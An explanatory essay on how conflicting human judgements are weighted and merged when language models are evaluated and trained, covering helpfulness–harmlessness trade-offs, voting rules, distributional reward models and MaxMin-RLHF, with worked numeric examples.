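Criteria that suit one group of users may also be wrong for another. Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, where, for example, a good answer should give 119 as the emergency number. They then had an automatic grader apply both the adapted criteria and a plain translation of the originals. Its verdicts differed between the two versions on 17.7% of the criteria they had changed, compared with 7.3% when it repeated the same grading. The overall ranking of 18 models changed much less, so a ranking can stay stable even when many verdicts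 are wrong.

AI-written rubrics can introduce a trade-off that no person chose. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people choosing between answers were only 61.0% accurate when they used AI-written rubrics. An AI judge's accuracy fell from 83.0% with human-written rubrics to 54.0% with AI-written ones. In one safety case, the AI-written rubric placed literal obedience to the request above safety, which led to accepting content that broke the rules.

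### A worked example with two models

Imagine that annotators rate two models from 0 to 100 on both criteria. Model A scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, and model B scores 65 and 90. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has the rest, their combined scores are

A: 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w

B: 65w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 25w

The scores are equal when 45w = 30, or w = 2/3. B wins if helpfulness has less than two thirds of the weight, and A wins if it has more.

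An evaluator could instead set a minimum harmlessness score and choose the most helpful model that meets it. The table shows the results of both methods on the same ratings.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 77.5 | B |
| Two thirds on helpfulness | 73.3 | 73.3 | Tie |
| 80% on helpfulness | 76 | 70 | A |
| Harmlessness of at least 50, then helpfulness | 80 | 65 | A |
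| Harmlessness of at least 70, then helpfulness | Excluded | 65 | B |
| Harmlessness of at least 95, then helpfulness | Excluded | Excluded | Neither |

A minimum harmlessness score of 70 reverses A's win with 80% of the weight on helpfulness. A minimum of 50 reverses B's win with equal weights, because harmlessness above the minimum earns no credit. A minimum of 95 rules out both models, whereas a weighted ranking always puts some model first.

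The units of the scores affect the result as much as the weights do. Suppose harmlessness is the share of answers that annotators consider safe, which is 98% for A and 99.5% for B. With equal weights, A now wins by 89 to 82.25, although it gives four times as many unsafe answers as B. B wins only if harmlessness has more than 15/(15 + 1.5), or about 91%, of the weight.

### Whether separate scores remove the conflict

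Dai and colleagues argue that labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately keeps the tension between them from biasing crowdworkers' feedback. The agreement rates they report give this claim some support. An annotator who only judges which answer is safer doesn't have to weigh safety against helpfulness.

The researchers still had to make that decision when they used the labels. The multiplier adjusts automatically to meet a limit, but the researchers chose that limit and tightened it after the first round. The *HELM Instruct* researchers made the decision when they named an overall winner, and the *ProfBench* experts made it when they set the weights.

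A model that is better on every criterion, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in Prolific's study, wins with any set of positive weights. An evaluator can also publish the separate scores and leave the weighting to users, so that a homework service for children and a company that tests computer security can pick different models. Ouyang and colleagues similarly thought that customers should probably be able to configure what a model refuses.

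But a developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and a public ranking has to put one model first. An evaluator who sets no weights and sorts models by helpfulness alone is still making a choice, because this gives harmlessness a weight of zero. With separate scores, readers who disagree with the weights or the limit can recalculate the result, which they can't do if the evaluator collected only overall preferences.

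## How conflicting votes are combined

Annotators who judge by the same criterion still disagree, so an evaluator with several judgements of each answer needs a rule for merging them. The two commonest rules, majority vote and averaging, can pick different winners. Suppose three people rate two answers from 1 to 5:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
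| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |

A majority vote chooses A, because two of the three people rated it one point higher than B. The resulting label doesn't show how strongly the third person preferred B, and it would be the same if all three had preferred A. Averaging chooses B, because the third person rated it four points higher, which outweighs the other two people's one-point preferences for A. But averaging gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale, and it hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3.

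### Merging whole rankings

Open Assistant's volunteers ranked several replies at once. Kilcher and colleagues wanted to train a generally capable assistant and thought individual rankings varied too much to rely on, so they merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers ranked each one above the other.
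2. Sort the winning results from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept the results in that order, but skip any that would create a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
4. Put the reply that no other reply beats at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In the paper's example, two volunteers rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. A and B each beat C by 3 votes to 0, and A beats B by 2 to 1. These results don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, which doesn't show that the third volunteer preferred B to A.

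A cycle can appear even when every volunteer is consistent. Imagine nine volunteers with these rankings:

| Volunteers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

B beats C 7 to 2, A beats B 6 to 3, and C beats A 5 to 4. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results, which together place A above C, so it skips the third. The merged ranking is again A, B, C, although five of the nine volunteers prefer C to A. A reward model trained on this ranking would learn to score A above C, just as it would if all nine volunteers had agreed.

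Ranked pairs always puts a reply first if it beats every other reply head-to-head. Such a reply can't be part of a cycle because no other reply beats it, so the method never skips any of its wins.

### One score for people who want different things

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes also combines them, so it is a voting rule, though developers may not think of it as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as who voted, which criterion they applied or whether they made a mistake.

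Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

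To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 60% of students have high incomes and 40% have low incomes, and that each answer has the following value to them out of 10:

| Answer | High-income students (60%) | Low-income students (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the grant | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B: includes the grant | 7 | 9 | 7.8 |
| C: covers only the grant | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |

If students compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher score. The votes don't show that the majority would lose one point with B while the minority would lose eight with A. They would be the same if A were worth 8.9 to low-income students, but then A would have the higher average value.

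Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that Bradley–Terry scores do rank answers by average value if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each answer's value. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but a conflict between two groups of students doesn't.

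With more than two answers, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count:

BC(a) = the average, over all other answers b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in this order if every pair is equally likely to be compared and there is unlimited data. This is because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

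When students compare all three college answers, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A's Borda count, the average of these shares, is 0.6. Only 40% prefer B to A, but all of them prefer B to C, so B's count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2, and B therefore ranks first. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of students prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

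Adding an answer that nobody ranks first has reversed the order of the other two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of RLHF's usual training method, which can pass over an answer that beats every other answer head-to-head. Ranked pairs would choose A here. But B is better on average and far better for low-income students, so overriding the majority happens to give a better result. Neither rule takes into account how much the students stand to gain or lose.

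The Borda count also rewards dishonest votes. If the high-income students falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6.

Real training data only roughly meets the theorem's conditions. An election has fixed candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, citing earlier work, that a language model can write a vast number of answers and changes while developers are still collecting votes.

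Siththaranjan and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each answer, so two answers get equal Borda counts whether all users are indifferent between them or evenly split. Any single score fails to distinguish these cases. But a developer who picks one of the two answers at random disappoints half the users if they are split, and nobody if they are all indifferent.

### Predicting the range of judgements

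A reward model can keep more of this information by predicting how people's judgements of an answer will vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and Zhang and colleagues later found this approach modestly useful for identifying pairs of answers that people disagree about.

They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness votes without telling the model which criterion applied to each vote. One version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained only on helpfulness votes, 77% when trained only on harmlessness votes and 53% when trained on both. The drop shows that the model detected an unlabelled conflict in the combined data.

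The researchers also gave reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model ranks the answers by a single score, but a distributional one predicts a range of scores for each answer and can rank them by the low end of that range, here the 1st percentile. For example, if a harmful but useful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, its 1st percentile on a normal curve is about −2.7. A safe refusal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −1.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

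| Reward model | Votes used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low end of the predicted range. Predicting a range wasn't enough, since the distributional model chose harmful answers more often than the ordinary one when it ranked answers by their mean scores. With the low end, accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. The test covered only the reward models' choices between prepared answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained this way would behave. Using the low end could also make a chatbot avoid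 harmless answers that a few people strongly dislike.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, predict what share of people would place an answer in each of six categories. Each category has a fixed reward:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The training penalty depends on how far a prediction is from the truth. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. If a model wrongly places the 10% in "not helpful, harmless", they are off by 1.5 points on the reward scale, and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it places them in "not helpful, harmful", the penalty is 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification tasks, is the same for both mistakes.

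To train the chatbot, however, the researchers turn the predicted shares back into one number by averaging the rewards. An answer that half of people find helpful and harmless and half find helpful but harmful gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. An answer that nobody considers harmful, but that two thirds find neutral and one third unhelpful, also gets 0. The chatbot therefore receives the same reward for both answers, even though the reward model predicts different shares for them.

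Li and colleagues had no suitable data from a real crowd and considered it too expensive to collect, so they had a commercial language model estimate the shares and play characters such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager. Human judges then compared the finished chatbots, choosing the best of five answers to each prompt. The chatbot trained with the new penalty won 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. A version that predicted the same six categories but used cross-entropy won 17.8%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the penalty rather than from predicting a distribution.

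### Results for each group

An average across groups can stay the same while a minority's results get much worse. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on votes from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' relative size. GPT-4 simulated the people in both groups. The last column of the table below is an average calculated from the published accuracies, with each group weighted by its share of the people.

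| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who tested the model on the same mix of people as in training would see about 69% accuracy at both 1:1 and 10:1. Only separate results for each group would show that, at 10:1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on one reward must leave some groups with a worse model than they could have had. The guaranteed minimum loss grows as a group becomes smaller and its tastes more unusual.

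To report results by group, the evaluator has to choose the groups, recruit enough people from each, and collect personal information about them. With 25 people in a group, a win rate near 50% on a single pair has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A group's overall result can also hide disagreement among its members. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured agreement about toxic answers within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, and found that Krippendorff's alpha ranged from only 0.33 to 0.44.

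### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF goes further than reporting and changes what the chatbot learns. It starts with one reward model for each expected group and no information about who belongs where. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their votes, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The chatbot then learns according to the rule

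maximise the lowest of E[R₁], E[R₂], …, E[R_K]

where E[R₁] is the average reward that the first group's model gives to the chatbot's answers, and K is the number of groups. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise it, with the usual penalty for departing too far from the original model. Applied to the college example, the rule picks B, whose lowest value to either group is 7, compared with 1 for A and 2 for C.

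Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, with a simulated population in which 80% liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three pairs of simulated groups. The table compares MaxMin-RLHF with ordinary RLHF trained on ten times as many people from the majority as from the minority. Each figure is a win rate against the model before this training, as judged by GPT-4.

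| Pair of groups | Majority, ordinary | Majority, MaxMin | Minority, ordinary | Minority, MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The minorities gained 10 to 15 points, and the majorities lost nothing. Even with the mix of groups most favourable to ordinary RLHF, the majority lost only about one point. But the test had just 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The simulated users also fell into unusually clear groups, and the method sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real people's tastes may not divide so clearly. The groups' wishes were also often compatible, as when one wanted positive reviews and another wanted short ones. No answer can satisfy both a group that wants the details of a car theft and one that wants them withheld.

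Another drawback is that the method needs a reward model for every group and enough votes from each person to tell which group they belong to. If it identifies a small group with extreme or malicious wishes, the chatbot has to serve that group first. Rewards from different groups are hard to compare, since adding 5 to every score in one group's Bradley–Terry model leaves its predictions unchanged but may change which group counts as worst off.

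A developer could instead take a fixed weighted sum of the groups' rewards, which raises the same questions as weighting helpfulness against harmlessness. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine separately trained models, finds practical limitations in both approaches.

### Acceptable answers lost in merging

People may accept several answers even when they have a favourite, but a forced choice can't record this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups often see the same issue differently. Their example is the year of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed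 in 1963. A rule that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of these dates.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A single-winner rule would drop the second answer.

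The 79% is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. The written reasons also show that at least some of the discarded answers had real support. But the count alone can't establish a consensus on any particular prompt, and a sample of 20 people is too small to represent a country.

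The study gives stronger evidence that single-winner rules exaggerate small differences. Answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position C won 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73. First place was tied on 44 prompts, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may account for much of A's lead in wins.

### How merging changes a trained model

Ali and colleagues tested whether these choices affect the resulting models. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers about gender, and used them to train seven language models. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings of a given quality differed in 85% of cases. The researchers merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much less toxic the models became with each method.

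| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating, which did hardly better than using only the first person's rating. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, perhaps because the average still changes when a minority finds an answer toxic. Requiring full agreement did worst, but people agreed so rarely that this rule may have left little training data.

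Rating scales with more points also lowered the toxicity score more, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version excluded neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having fewer ratings.

The mix of annotators had a smaller effect in this experiment. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Replacing a majority vote with individual ratings changed toxicity more than that. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White people's ratings instead of Black people's raised them by 0.046.

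Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives also improves safety. Their results support this for toxicity, but GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' answers. A lower toxicity score doesn't show that the people who had been outvoted preferred the new answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whose judgments its scores matched when people disagreed.

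### Reporting votes and choosing an answer

An evaluator doesn't have to merge conflicting votes, even if a developer eventually does. A chatbot usually has to send one reply, and Chua and colleagues point out that even methods designed for diverse preferences, such as MaxMin-RLHF, can end up with one answer per prompt.

For the college question, an evaluator can report that 60% of students prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, that low-income students rate it 1 out of 10, and that the answer that includes the grant would serve both groups reasonably well. A developer who sees only "A won with 60%" can't know that choosing A would make some students miss their chance of financial aid. Publishing individual votes under anonymous identifiers, with ties counted separately, also lets other people combine the same votes using a different rule.

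The developer still has to choose a rule, and the right one depends on what is at stake. A majority vote is reasonable for deciding whether recipes should use numbered steps, because the people outvoted lose little. If an error could seriously harm someone's health or education, protecting the worst-off group is easier to justify, even if most users find the answer slightly less convenient.

In some cases the developer can avoid choosing between groups. A reply about Malaysian independence can give both dates and explain the difference, and a chatbot can ask an applicant whether they need financial aid. This doesn't work for every dispute, since a reply can't be both short and long. A length setting would let each user decide, but the developer would still have to choose the default.
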